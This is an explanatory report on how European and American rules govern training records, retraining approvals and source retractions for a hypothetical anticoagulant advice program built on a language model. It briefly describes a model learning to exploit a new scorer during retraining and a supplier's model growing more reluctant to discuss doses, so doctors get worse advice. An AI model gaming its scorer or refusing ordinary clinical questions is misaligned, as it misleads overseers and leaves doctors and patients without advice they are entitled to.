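Of the two laws in Europe, only the MDR currently governs the device's file. Its Annex II covers everything from hip implants to software and doesn't mention training, but it requires enough information to understand the design stages and a description of how the manufacturer developed and validated its software. Choosing a graph and a formula was a design stage, so a notified body could ask about both. It would have more trouble requiring an error rate for the publisher's entries, unless the manufacturer's risk analysis listed false entries as a hazard. If the analysis didn't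 list them, the notified body could ask why.

Annex IV of the AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the reward, because the provider must state what the system is designed to optimise for. A notified body should insist on the reward formula, since that is what the training software optimised. The anticoagulant program's maker might instead answer "safe and useful advice about anticoagulants", which describes what the company hoped for. The annex also covers where training data came from and how it was labelled, though its example of labelling is supervised learning, in which a model learns from correct answers.

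Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the company can put its MDR and AI Act documentation in a single file, and small companies can use a simplified form. The Commission can also amend Annex IV without a new law to keep up with technical progress. It could add reward sources and scorers to the Annex IV list with one sentence.

### When another company chose the rewards

The anticoagulant program's maker can keep a complete record of its own training and still know nothing about the rewards used to train the general model it started from. Suppose that model's developer used thousands of medical rubrics, and a few rewarded advice to stop warfarin before minor dental work, when doctors usually advise patients to keep taking it. The device maker never saw those rubrics, and its drug graph contains nothing about dentistry, so its own training would probably not correct the bad advice.

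The FDA asks a company that uses a pre-trained model to "specify the dataset that was used for pre-training" and explain how it obtained the model. The maker of a scan reader built on a model that learned from a public collection of photographs can do this in a sentence or two. The maker of the anticoagulant program can say where it got its general model, but it can't list the training data. Even a complete list might leave out the rubrics, because language-model developers use "pre-training" to mean the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, before it is trained on rewards.

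The AI Act puts some of this burden on the model's developer. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must keep two sets of documentation. The Annex XI set goes to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request, and the Annex XII set goes to companies that build products on the model. These duties began to apply in August 2025, three years before the high-risk duties reach medical devices, so a device maker can already ask for the Annex XII set.

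The FDA has suggested a voluntary alternative called a Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would send confidential information about its model directly to the agency, and device companies could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2026) compares this to the arrangement for gel capsules. A capsule manufacturer may not want to tell a drug company what its capsules contain, but the FDA has to know before it can assess the drug.

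| Information about the general model | AI Office or national authority (Annex XI) | Device maker (Annex XII) | FDA master file, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and provenance of training data | Required | Required | Suggested |
| Training methods and key design choices | Required | Absent | Absent |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Limitations | Arguable | Required | Suggested, with failure modes |
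| Results on medical tests | Arguable | Arguable | Suggested |

The device maker thus gets less documentation than the authorities do, and the omissions include the part about rewards. It could argue that medical rubrics belong under the provenance of training data, or that it needs to know about the rubrics to understand the model's limitations. The second argument is better because the Act requires the developer to give its customers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, though the developer may still protect its trade secrets.

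A notified body is a private organisation, so it cannot request the fuller Annex XI file and sees only what the device maker passes on. The AI Office could learn that a developer had used faulty medical rubrics to reward a model while the notified body certified a device built on that model.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Mu and colleagues built their medical model on a small open model from Meta, and a device manufacturer might well do the same. The manufacturer could then test the model as much as it liked, but might have no documents about the open model's training.

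The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025, is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply. Its documentation form keeps the same division between information for authorities and information for customers. Signatories also agree to answer customers' requests for further information needed to use the model properly. The anticoagulant program's maker would probably learn more from asking a specific question, such as "Which medical rubrics and judge models did you use?", than from the standard form.

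A device maker that trains a general model further can itself become the provider of a general-purpose model. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used for the original training. Training on a few thousand questions about anticoagulants would use far less, so the device maker would have no duties under Annex XI for its own rewards, and Annex IV would have to cover them. Afdideh and colleagues cite an objection that computing power is a poor measure, because some techniques change a model's behaviour substantially with little of it. Kansal and Jha's results show that reinforcement learning on a medical graph can be one of these techniques.

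### Why a developer might not file

Hall Render gives a longer list of what a master file could contain, including the model's architecture, the uses it supports, its safety guardrails, its performance for different groups of patients, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. Covington (2026) adds that developers could submit the information as model cards. One file could serve every device company that uses the model, so the FDA wouldn't have to review the same material repeatedly. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

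According to Innolitics, the FDA had already suggested, in its minutes of a 2024 consultation on a proposed device, a master file for a model used as a component of another company's product.

The list doesn't include rewards, so a developer could describe in detail the text its model learned from and leave out the medical rubrics that later shaped its advice. The FDA could close this gap by asking developers to name any judge models and medical reward sources, which might take a page. The agency still has time to do this, since the discussion paper is meant to inform future guidance, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive.

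Getting developers to file at all may be harder. The FDA recognises that they have little reason to do so, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A capsule manufacturer depends on drug companies for its income and would lose customers if it refused to file, but for the developer of a large general model, medical devices are probably a small part of the business. Filing also means trusting the FDA with valuable secrets, and a promise to announce updates could be inconvenient for a company that changes its models often. Innolitics hopes that developers will see disclosure as a way to attract customers, which seems more likely for a small company that specialises in medical models than for the largest developers.

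After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the American College of Radiology asked for draft guidance on how to evaluate and monitor foundation models, RAPS reported. The provider groups that Vaidya described want technology companies to be accountable for these tools. If they are right, the general model's developer bears some of the responsibility for the dental advice, because the device maker could not see the rubrics. The FDA's proposal would leave all of that responsibility with the device maker.

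A master file would also give the FDA's reviewer information that the applicant doesn't have. For example, if the general model's developer used a set of rubrics as rewards and the device maker unknowingly took its test questions from the same set, only the reviewer could notice the overlap. But the reviewer might be unable to explain the objection without revealing the developer's secret. In Europe, by contrast, the device maker learns a little and decides what to pass on.

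The device maker can itself find out which errors probably came from the general model by testing that model before training it further. Suppose the company's pharmacists have verified 400 dangerous drug interactions. The company asks the general model about each one several times, because its answers vary, and it gets 30 wrong. The finished program gets 22 wrong, including 14 that the general model also got wrong, so those 14 were probably inherited. The other eight are new, and the company should look for their cause in its own rewards, worked examples and prompt.

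This takes little work because the answer key already exists, and the company should record the results next to the name of the starting model. It should also record what it asked the developer and how the developer replied. A reviewer who reads that the developer refused to name its medical rubrics knows where to test more thoroughly, but a blank entry could mean that nobody asked.

### Forms for the record, and how much companies disclose

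Researchers have already designed forms for much of this. *Reward Reports*, a 2022 proposal by Gilbert and colleagues, suggests that developers of reinforcement learning systems keep a document stating what the system is optimising for and the assumptions behind that choice, and revise it as the system changes. The proposal came before the current medical models and was aimed largely at systems that affect the world they learn from, such as recommendation software. Annex IV also requires the proposal's central item, a statement of what the system is optimising for.

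*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme, with a datasheet for each data set, a card for each model and a provenance file that links the two. The provenance file records each step of development, its inputs and outputs, and the person or program responsible. Each version of the data, code and model has its own hash. A reviewer could then use software to find which training run produced the released model, or what changed between two versions.

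The scheme has eight types of step: extraction, removal of patients' identities, text clean-up, labelling, splitting the data, training, evaluation and release. None covers rewards. The closest is labelling, where developers record the guideline version, the annotators, the rule for settling disagreements and the reliability of the labels. A company could enter its scorer as the annotator, but the form has no field for the reward formula or the judge's prompt. It would be simple to add a ninth type for scoring.

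The scheme's recommendation on rules of thumb suits rewards particularly well. When labels come from such a rule, Imanov and colleagues want developers to give their reasons for using it and plan to repeat key experiments with a different one. The half mark for partial support is a rule of thumb, so the anticoagulant program's maker could repeat a small training run with zero credit for partial support and report whether the program's advice changed.

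Imanov and colleagues demonstrated their forms on 498,000 artificial clinical notes and a model with about 100 million weights that finds identifying details and assigns diagnosis codes. This shows that developers can complete the forms for a small, conventional model, but not whether reviewers would find more faults with the forms than without them.

The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues describes any change to a trained model by what changes, why, what data the change needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects, and what type of model it is. Their survey links these descriptions to the FDA's change control plans, the MDR and the AI Act, so that a company could use the same terms with several regulators. But these descriptions are too general to replace the record. Kansal and Jha's best and worst reward formulas would have the same description, because both adjusted the same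 type of model with the same type of data.

Current practice falls well short of any of these forms. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of older and recent FDA submissions, which they say reveal "a persistent lack of transparency" and missing technical details. The public summary for UpDoc, the insulin app, for example, doesn't mention a language model. But outsiders usually see only the public documents, and a detail missing from them may still be in the confidential file. The audits are therefore good evidence that hospitals and researchers know little about how these devices were made, but much weaker evidence about what the FDA's reviewers know.

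### Secrecy and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of the record private. The reward formula may be the most valuable part, because a competitor could license the same graph and would then need only the formula. A company can still keep the record and show it to a regulator without publishing it, as device makers already do with confidential designs. Hospitals could get a shorter version with the source's name, release date and known gaps.

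The graph's publisher also has confidential information to protect, and its licence may forbid the company to hand over a copy. Imanov and colleagues dealt with a similar problem for patient records. Their smallest provenance file contains hashes, logs and summary statistics, which a developer can share without sharing the data. The anticoagulant program's maker could do the same with the graph. A regulator needs the original file to check a hash, so the licence should require the publisher to keep old releases and let a regulator inspect them.

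Measuring the error rates is the most expensive part of the documentation, because pharmacists have to check entries and mark answers. Storing the saved answers is inexpensive. If the program wrote four answers to each of 20,000 questions and went through the questions ten times, it would produce 800,000 answers, which would take up 2.4 gigabytes at about 3 kilobytes each. Training software can write most of the log automatically. Reconstructing a missing record years later could cost far more than keeping it, and may be impossible if the judge model no longer exists.

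Device makers have objected to the amount of documentation in the FDA's draft, and RAPS reported that the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA recommended a comprehensive revision. AdvaMed warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach" because AI devices differ widely in complexity and risk. That is a fair objection to requiring a full audit of every reward source. If rewards changed a company's model as little as they changed Lung-R1, the company would do better to document its worked examples in detail.

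The objection is weaker for the basic entries. Engineers must know the source, release, scorer, formula and training log to run the training, so writing them down takes hours rather than weeks. A company could reasonably submit these for every device, and add error rates where the rewards changed the model's advice or a mistake could seriously harm a patient.

More forms could also give reviewers false confidence. Imanov and colleagues propose tracking how complete a datasheet is and blocking a release if completeness drops. This would catch a missing release number, but a company could still accurately fill in every field for a graph with 40 false entries about dangerous interactions.

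## Which retraining changes need a regulator's approval

A complete training record for the anticoagulant program describes one run with the January 2026 release of the drug-interaction graph. When the publisher issues its April release, the company has to decide whether to train the model again, and whether it needs a regulator's permission to sell the new version. Six different events can raise these questions:

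- The publisher updates the graph, and the company retrains the model with it.
- The company retrains with a new version of the scorer, perhaps because a supplier has withdrawn the language model that split answers into claims.
- The company changes the reward weights, for instance by giving partly supported claims no credit instead of half a mark, and retrains.
- The company replaces the graph with another publisher's and retrains.
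- The publisher updates the graph, but the company doesn't retrain.
- The developer of the general language model changes it.

In both markets, the rules on changes apply to the device, so a company can load a new graph onto its own training servers without a regulator's approval. Retraining does change the device, because it produces new weights, and it can alter advice unrelated to the updated entries. Suppose the April release corrects 60 of the graph's 40,000 entries. The January version of the program gave correct advice on 395 of the 400 dangerous interactions, and the retrained version does so on 396. Even with this small improvement in the total, the new version may have made four new mistakes while fixing all five old ones.

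### The American tests

A company with a 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out this test and a stricter one for PMA devices, whose makers generally need approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. If the anticoagulant program reached the market through De Novo, the 510(k) test would apply to later changes.

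The company applies the test itself. If it decides a change doesn't need a submission, it records the change and its reasons in its quality system, and the FDA may not see them until an inspection.

Retraining on a new graph release will often meet the test, because the company retrains to change the program's advice about some interactions, a few of which can be fatal. The company would struggle to argue that the update matters for patients but couldn't significantly affect safety. Under the FDA's general guidance on modifications, even a change meant to make a device significantly safer is likely to need a new 510(k).

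Four submissions a year would hardly be practical. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. By the time it cleared a model trained on the April release, the publisher would be about to replace that release.

### Plans authorised in advance

Congress dealt with this problem in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes need no new 510(k) or PMA supplement as long as they are consistent with the plan and keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*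 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and example devices as the December 2024 text, which is the source of the quotations and details below.

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the company can test. The company also states whether people or software will make the changes, whether every customer will get the same version, and how often updates will come. For the anticoagulant program, the description could list one change, which engineers would make once a quarter for all hospitals.

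The **modification protocol** explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four components, and the FDA offers a long list of questions about them. Several apply to rewards, although the agency wrote none of them with rewards in mind:

- On data, the FDA asks how data sets will keep up with clinical practice, when the company will remove obsolete data, and how it will prevent tampering. It also asks whether the company will determine the reference standard automatically, and whether the standard for the update differs from the one behind the original authorisation.
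- On retraining, it asks what triggers a new run and which parts of the device will change, including loss functions and "optimization methods and criteria".
- On performance evaluation, it wants pass marks that the company sets in advance, and a comparison with both the original version and the latest one. It also asks whether the device's errors are correlated with errors in the reference standard, which they would be if the company wrote the test from the graph used for rewards.
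- On update procedures, it asks how the new version will reach users, what the company will tell them, how it will monitor the device, and whether it can go back to an earlier version.

The **impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The company must then follow the plan exactly. If a new version fails a test and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release that version. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally makes it "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires another submission. But a company can propose a plan without risking the whole application, because the FDA can authorise the device without the plan if they can't agree on it.

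Companies were using such plans before Congress acted. Covington dates the first to 2020, and one of the earliest was for Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports that lawyers at a food and drug law conference in June 2025 discussed the "burgeoning global adoption" of these plans.

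Outsiders see only part of a plan because companies can leave trade secrets out of a device's public summary. The FDA recommends that the summary cover the planned changes, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will hear about updates. A reward formula would probably count as a trade secret. As Afdideh and colleagues note, audits of submissions have already found technical details missing. The public documents for UpDoc, the insulin app, do include a clear limit on its plan, which is that no change may alter the fixed dosing logic. A hospital would learn less from a summary that only announced periodic retraining to improve accuracy.

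### Does "new data" include a new reward source?

A company might have an authorised plan that allows it to retrain on new data. The FDA lists better performance from "re-training the AI model based on new data" among the changes suitable for a plan, provided that the data are from the intended population and "from the same type and range of input signal".

The argument for including a new graph release rests on the FDA's definition of training data, which covers data that a manufacturer uses "in procedures and training algorithms to build an AI model". A graph that supplies rewards fits this definition at least as well as it fits the AI Act's. FDA staff said in a webinar that commenters on the draft had asked the agency to clarify what it meant by training, tuning and testing data.

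The phrase about input signals suggests the opposite. The FDA was thinking of a monitor that learns from more heart recordings, or a scan reader that learns from more scans. The anticoagulant program's input is a doctor's question, not the graph. The risks also differ, because a few bad recordings among thousands do little harm, while one careless batch of graph entries can reverse many rewards.

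One of the FDA's hypothetical examples comes closer to settling the matter. A company has a plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. It retrains the software on new data but has to use "a reference standard that was different from the one described in the Modification Protocol". The FDA says the company needs a new marketing submission, even though the plan covered the retraining.

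The answer key that the company makes from the graph is a reference standard for training, so, as in the ventilator example, switching to another publisher's graph would fall outside the company's plan. Whether switching to the April release would also fall outside it depends on how the company described the standard. If the protocol specifies the January 2026 release, the April release is a different standard. If it specifies "the publisher's current quarterly release, which pharmacists compile and check", the April release is the same standard with newer contents, and the plan probably covers it.

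A third, more worrying possibility is that the protocol might describe the tests in detail but not mention rewards. The company could then change its graph, its scorer or its formula without contradicting the plan, and argue that it had only retrained the model. The FDA could reasonably reply that it expects a protocol to identify which parts of the device will change and how. But it would be better to prevent the dispute by asking about the reference standard and the optimisation criteria before authorising the plan. A reviewer who doesn't know that a graph supplied the rewards has no particular reason to press for those answers.

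### Approval in Europe

Under Annex IX of the MDR, the maker of a class III device needs its notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety and performance or the conditions of use. Annex X has a similar rule for companies that choose to have a notified body examine a representative specimen of the device. This test doesn't include the word "significantly", which makes it closer to the American rule for PMA devices than to the 510(k) rule. For class IIb software, the notified body examines the technical documentation of only a sample of devices, and the clearest duty is to report planned substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. The anticoagulant program could fall in either class, so the company should agree with its notified body before the first update on which changes it has to report.

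The AI Act will add a second test from August 2028, when a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

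It is unclear whether the exception covers the anticoagulant program, because the Act's recitals describe this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, and the program stays fixed until engineers retrain it and release a new version. But the company may not need the exception, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes. If the company describes its quarterly updates in the original file and the notified body assesses them, retraining as described should not count as a substantial modification.

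That protection applies only under the AI Act, not the MDR, so even if the notified body assessed the quarterly updates in 2028, it might still have to approve each one as a change that could affect safety. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a predetermined change control plan. Changes within the plan would need no separate approval. The Digital Omnibus left this part of the bill untouched, so companies can't rely on it yet.

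The AI Act exempts devices already on sale in August 2028 until their design changes significantly, and retraining could count as such a change. A company that replaced its graph in 2029 to improve its knowledge source might then have to meet the Act's rules on training data for the first time.

The table applies these rules to the six events. Most entries are interpretations of general rules, because no regulator has ruled on any of them.

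| Event | US, no plan | US, with a plan | EU, MDR | EU, AI Act (from August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph updated, model retrained | New 510(k) likely if advice on serious interactions could change | No submission if the plan describes the releases and the company follows it | Approval if safety or performance could be affected | Not substantial if planned and assessed |
| New scorer version, model retrained | New 510(k) likely unless the effect is clearly small | Covered only if the plan has a rule for accepting new versions | Approval if safety or performance could be affected | Substantial if unplanned and compliance is affected |
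| Reward weights changed, model retrained | New 510(k) likely | Covered only within a stated range | Approval likely | Substantial if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| Graph replaced, model retrained | New 510(k) likely | Outside a plan written for the old graph | Approval likely | Probably substantial |
| Graph updated, model not retrained | No submission | No submission, and no duty to retrain | No approval | No new assessment |
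| General model changed by its developer | Same test as for the company's own changes, once the new model is in the device | Difficult to cover, because the developer decides what changes | Approval if safety or performance could be affected | Substantial if unplanned and compliance is affected |

The MDR column assumes a class III device. The fifth row would also differ if the program looked up the graph while answering doctors, because a new release of the graph would then change the device without any retraining.

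The third row deserves more caution than its technical name suggests, because the formula alone made a large difference in Kansal and Jha's experiments. A company that treats a new formula as routine tuning and a new graph as a serious change may be misjudging which is riskier.

### A sample plan for quarterly updates

The anticoagulant program's maker could cover the first row of the table with an entry like the one below. The numbers are illustrative, and the maker would justify each one in a real plan.

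| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Once a quarter, engineers retrain the same general model with the publisher's newest graph release. All hospitals get the same version. |
| Kept fixed | The general model, the scorer and its prompts, the matching rule, the half mark for partial support, the reward weights and the method of writing practice questions |
| Limits on the release | The publisher's pharmacists compile it by the same method as before. It changes no more than 800 of 40,000 entries (2 percent) and no more than 20 of the 400 on dangerous interactions. |
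| Check before training | Two pharmacists verify every new or changed entry on a dangerous interaction against sources other than the graph. |
| Stopping rule | Every 25 training steps, a second scorer with a different source marks 300 fixed questions. Training stops if its marks fall twice in a row, and the company tests the copy saved before the fall. |
| Test 1: dangerous interactions | Three questions on each. If any answer is wrong, the program answers that question 20 more times, and two or more wrong answers fail the version. |
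| Test 2: ordinary cases | 1,000 patient cases from sources unrelated to the graph, which the developers never see. The new version must be no more than 2 percentage points worse than the original or the latest version, allowing for sampling error. |
| Failure | The company records it and doesn't release the version. It may retrain once per release. After two failed quarters in a row, it suspends the plan and consults the FDA. |
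| Rollback | The previous version stays ready for use. The company restores it within one working day if the new version gives dangerous advice that the old one didn't. |
| Information for users | Each version has its own identifier, the date of its graph release and a list of changed advice on dangerous interactions. |
| End of the plan | The company makes a new submission before more than 2,000 entries (5 percent) differ from the release behind the authorised version. |

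The limits on the release are meant to catch an unusual one. If the publisher normally changes 300 entries a quarter and then changes 3,000, it may have started using language models to extract entries. The graph would have the same name and publisher but a different method of establishing facts. The company should therefore get the publisher to agree to announce changes of method. If each quarterly update changed 300 entries that earlier updates had not, the program would reach the overall limit of 2,000 at the seventh update.

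If the first test rejected any version that gave a single wrong answer, it would reject a very good version more often than not, because the program picks its words partly at random. A version that answers each question correctly 99.9 percent of the time has only a 30 percent chance of answering all 1,200 without a mistake. The 20 repeats help distinguish bad luck from a lost warning, because a version with that 0.1 percent error rate would almost never fail them, while one that omitted a warning half the time would almost always fail.

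The company may retrain only once after a failure because each further attempt gives an unacceptable version another chance to pass the test. If each unacceptable version has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 10 percent with two attempts and about 40 percent with ten.

The comparison with the original version guards against slow decline. A program that got one point worse each quarter might pass every comparison with its predecessor and still be eight points worse after two years. But as medical facts change, the original version gives more outdated answers and becomes easier to beat. The company should therefore compare the new and original versions on cases where the correct answer hasn't changed, and report the other cases separately.

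Rollback can also remove useful warnings. Suppose the April release added warnings about five dangerous interactions, and the company withdraws it because of a fault in its dosing advice. The January version lacks those warnings, so the company would have to send hospitals a list of the five interactions when it rolls back to keep patients protected.

The FDA might not authorise this plan. The agency wants changes to be specific, but nobody knows in January what the publisher will change in April, so the company can specify only the procedure and its limits. The same is true of a plan to retrain on next year's scans, which the FDA accepts in principle. However, a graph release can change what counts as a correct answer as well as supply more examples. The FDA seems aware of the general difficulty. In its August 2026 discussion paper, as summarised by Digital Health Insights, it asks what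 should happen when a company can't fully specify future changes in advance.

### When the general model's developer makes the change

The effect of a developer's change to the general model depends mainly on where the model runs. If the anticoagulant program's maker downloaded the model and trained its own copy, a new version has no effect until the maker adopts it. If the developer hosts the model, the developer may be able to change what doctors see without the maker's knowledge.

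Such a change need not involve medical facts. Hall Render points out that outside models can affect how a device refuses requests, which content policies it follows and how it formats answers. If a developer made its model more reluctant to discuss doses, the program might tell a doctor to consult a specialist instead of recommending a lower dose of warfarin. The program's advice would be worse even though the device maker's rewards had not changed.

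The FDA has treated such changes as normal. In its questions to an advisory committee on generative devices, it assumed that the underlying models "will change over time" and that companies may know little about the models' training data. The discussion paper asks how device makers should detect and respond to these changes, and Covington reports that it mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means.

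Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate the right to stay on one exact version of a supplier's model and to receive notice of changes. In 2024 it also suggested to the FDA that a company could repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would work well for broad changes. If a change spoiled one answer in 100, a nightly test of 200 random questions would have an 87 percent chance of including an affected one. If it spoiled one in 1,000, the chance would be only 18 percent. A fixed set of questions would be even worse for rare faults, because repeating it would not reveal a fault it missed on the first night.

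A contract has limits too, because developers eventually retire old versions. The device maker then needs time to retrain on a new general model, test the result and get it authorised. Six months' notice could be too short if the FDA takes 90 days or more to review the change. A company that keeps its own copy of the weights avoids this deadline, which is a practical reason to build medical devices on models that the maker can download.

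Under the EU's AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the developer of a hosted model updates it without announcement, a court would probably find that the developer had changed its own general model, and that the device maker is responsible for the anticoagulant program that depends on that model. Read literally, however, the Act could make the developer the program's legal provider.

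### The FDA's options for change control

The discussion paper describes a range of approaches to changes in generative devices. According to Arnold & Porter, the lightest would require the company only to document a change in its quality system, and the heaviest would require the FDA to authorise the change first. PCCPs are one option between these. The paper also asks which changes companies could handle within their quality systems.

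Before retraining with a new scorer or reward formula, the company can estimate the size of the change by rescoring the answers saved from its last run. If it saved 800,000 answers, with four to each question, it can compare 200,000 groups of answers. If the highest-scoring answer changes in 1 percent of the groups, the change is probably minor and the company could document it itself. If it changes in 20 percent, the company is teaching the model something different and should expect to need authorisation. This check can't rule out new weaknesses, because the model may learn during retraining to exploit the new scorer with answers the old model never wrote. The company would still have to monitor the scores during training and test the finished program.

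Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering having companies retest a modified device "against the same capabilities" as before its first authorisation. This is sensible as long as the company updates the benchmark's answers. If the April release reflects new evidence that a drug is dangerous with apixaban, a January benchmark would count the retrained program's warning as an error and the old program's lack of a warning as correct.

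Two specialists responded differently to this part of the paper. Innolitics, which planned to file a comment, wants the FDA to require less evidence before sale in exchange for continuous testing afterwards. It compares a PCCP to writing software tests before the code, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved". Innolitics also sells such testing systems, so it would gain from the arrangement. Lenz is more doubtful. The FDA has suggested before that evidence from use could fill gaps in the evidence for authorisation, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the ideas about control after sale may require new legal powers.

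Lenz's point about the quality system rules is the most relevant to the fifth event, in which the publisher updates the graph and the company does nothing. Under those rules, a design change triggers new testing after release. But a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change. The anticoagulant program's weights stay the same while medical knowledge changes, so nothing prompts the company to test it again.

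The rules on changes therefore make leaving an ageing program alone the easiest option, because retraining it may require a 510(k) or a notified body's approval, or end an AI Act exemption. A PCCP makes updates easier but not compulsory, because the FDA doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a deviation. A company could get a plan for quarterly updates authorised, advertise it to hospitals and never carry out any of the updates.

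The FDA may be able to prevent this without a new law. When it authorises a type of device through De Novo, it can set special controls, which are binding requirements for that type. According to its guidance on plans, these may include specific requirements for a PCCP. For the anticoagulant program, a special control could set a maximum age for the graph release used to train the model. If the limit were a year, the company could skip retraining for a quarter or two, but would eventually have to retrain or show with current test cases that the old advice was still sound.

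## When the source is found to be wrong after the device is on sale

A limit on the age of a graph release would deal with knowledge that goes out of date gradually. But a source can lose its basis within weeks if a journal retracts a trial or a publisher corrects an entry. By then, a device trained on it may already be in hospitals.

In 2026, problems emerged in the evidence for avacopan, a drug for two rare diseases that inflame small blood vessels. The United States approved the drug in 2021 and Europe in 2022, both relying on one trial of 331 patients, ADVOCATE. In 2022, European rheumatologists advised doctors that they could consider the drug as a way to use less steroid. BioCentury's *CHMP joins FDA in challenging Tavneos’ approval basis* (2026) reports that the FDA raised concerns about the trial's data in January 2026. RheumNow's *NEJM Retracts Pivotal ADVOCATE Trial of FDA-Approved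 Avacopan* (2026) reports that someone had reassessed the main result for nine patients after the trial team closed the database and learned who had received the drug. The team first closed the database on 5 November 2019 (Geddes, *Avacopan (Tavneos)*, 2026), so the fault predated the approvals and the recommendations.

The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended revoking the authorisation on 25 June 2026, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial on 29 June. The European Commission revoked the authorisation on 4 August (American Pharmaceutical Review, *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings*, 2026). British and American regulators were still deciding at the end of August, according to Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*. Health Canada announces in *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* that Canada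 will also remove the drug, with supplies for existing patients until 22 May 2027.

Suppose the maker of the anticoagulant program also sells a program for doctors who treat these diseases. The maker trained the model in autumn 2025 with rubrics based on the 2022 recommendations, some of which gave points for suggesting avacopan. The program hasn't changed since then, but the main evidence for part of its advice is gone.

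The retraction doesn't prove that avacopan is ineffective, and the drug's American maker still defends it. A triple such as "avacopan treats vasculitis" is either in a graph or not, so a publisher has no simple way to record that the claim is now unproven. The right answer also depends on the country. In mid-August the drug had lost its authorisation in Germany but not in the United States, though hospitals in both countries might have been using identical copies of the program.

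### From the correction to the program's answers

The company first has to find out about the retraction. The rubrics come from guidelines, so someone has to trace the links from the retracted trial to the guidelines that relied on it. Xu and Glasziou (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found that retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 systematic reviews, and that 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews. The company can't count on guideline committees to correct this quickly. *Retiring a clinical guideline* (2025), a review from HIQA, Ireland's health quality authority, found handbooks for guideline writers that set expiry dates of five to ten years for guidelines.

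A newer source may also rely on retracted trials. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that 324 of 847 systematic reviews that used retracted trials came out after the retraction. Some reference managers automatically check a database of retracted papers. The company could run the same check every night if it had recorded the trials behind each rubric criterion, but not if it had recorded only "clinical guidelines".

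Next, the company looks for the training runs that used the affected criterion. Suppose the criterion rewarded suggesting avacopan in 90 practice questions. With four answers per question and ten passes, that makes 3,600 answers in 900 groups of four. The company deletes the criterion and rescores the saved answers. If the best answer changes in 300 groups, the criterion probably influenced the model. If the scores hardly change in any group, the company should look elsewhere, perhaps in the worked examples.

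It needs reward provenance to do all of this, but not to answer the most urgent question, whether the program recommends avacopan today. It can write test cases and run them through the program. If the program suggests the drug in 5 percent of its answers to such cases, 60 answers have a 95 percent chance of including at least one suggestion. A hospital could run this test without knowing anything about the training. The test is also better evidence than the record, because it detects a preference that the general model learned from medical articles before the company trained it.

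Provenance also helps the company find related errors. The 2022 recommendations presented avacopan as a way to reduce steroid doses, so another criterion might have rewarded low doses without naming the drug. A tester who asked only about avacopan would miss that. If the company then removed avacopan from the program's advice, the program might recommend the low steroid dose without the drug meant to make it possible, and the patient could be undertreated. A list of every criterion that depended on ADVOCATE would include the one on steroid doses.

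### Warning doctors and changing the program

A message to hospitals is the fastest response, and the company should send it without waiting for the law to change. *Avacopan (Tavneos®)* (2026), a statement from Germany's rheumatology society (DGRh), noted that the drug's authorisation remained valid until the Commission's final decision. Doctors could therefore still legally prescribe it in July, after the journal had retracted the trial, and needed to know about the problem.

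Restoring an earlier version of the program wouldn't help if the company had trained that version with the same rubrics. The company could instead filter out any sentence that mentions avacopan, but this could harm patients who already take the drug. Health Canada told doctors not to start new patients on avacopan, to keep monitoring the liver function of those still taking it and to discuss other treatments with them. ANSM (2026), the French medicines agency, told patients to stop immediately if they had signs of liver injury, but otherwise to see their doctor before stopping. The filter would remove all of this advice. A better temporary fix would be to show doctors their national regulator's current notice whenever the drug comes up.

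Retraining can remove the preference itself, though the new version may need a regulator's approval. If the company deletes the criterion and continues training from the current weights, the model may keep suggesting avacopan, because a weighted rubric neither rewards nor penalises what it doesn't list. Starting again from the general model removes what the model learned from the rewards, but the general model was probably trained on years of favourable articles about the drug. The company would do better to add a criterion that penalises the suggestion, then ask the model its 60 questions again.

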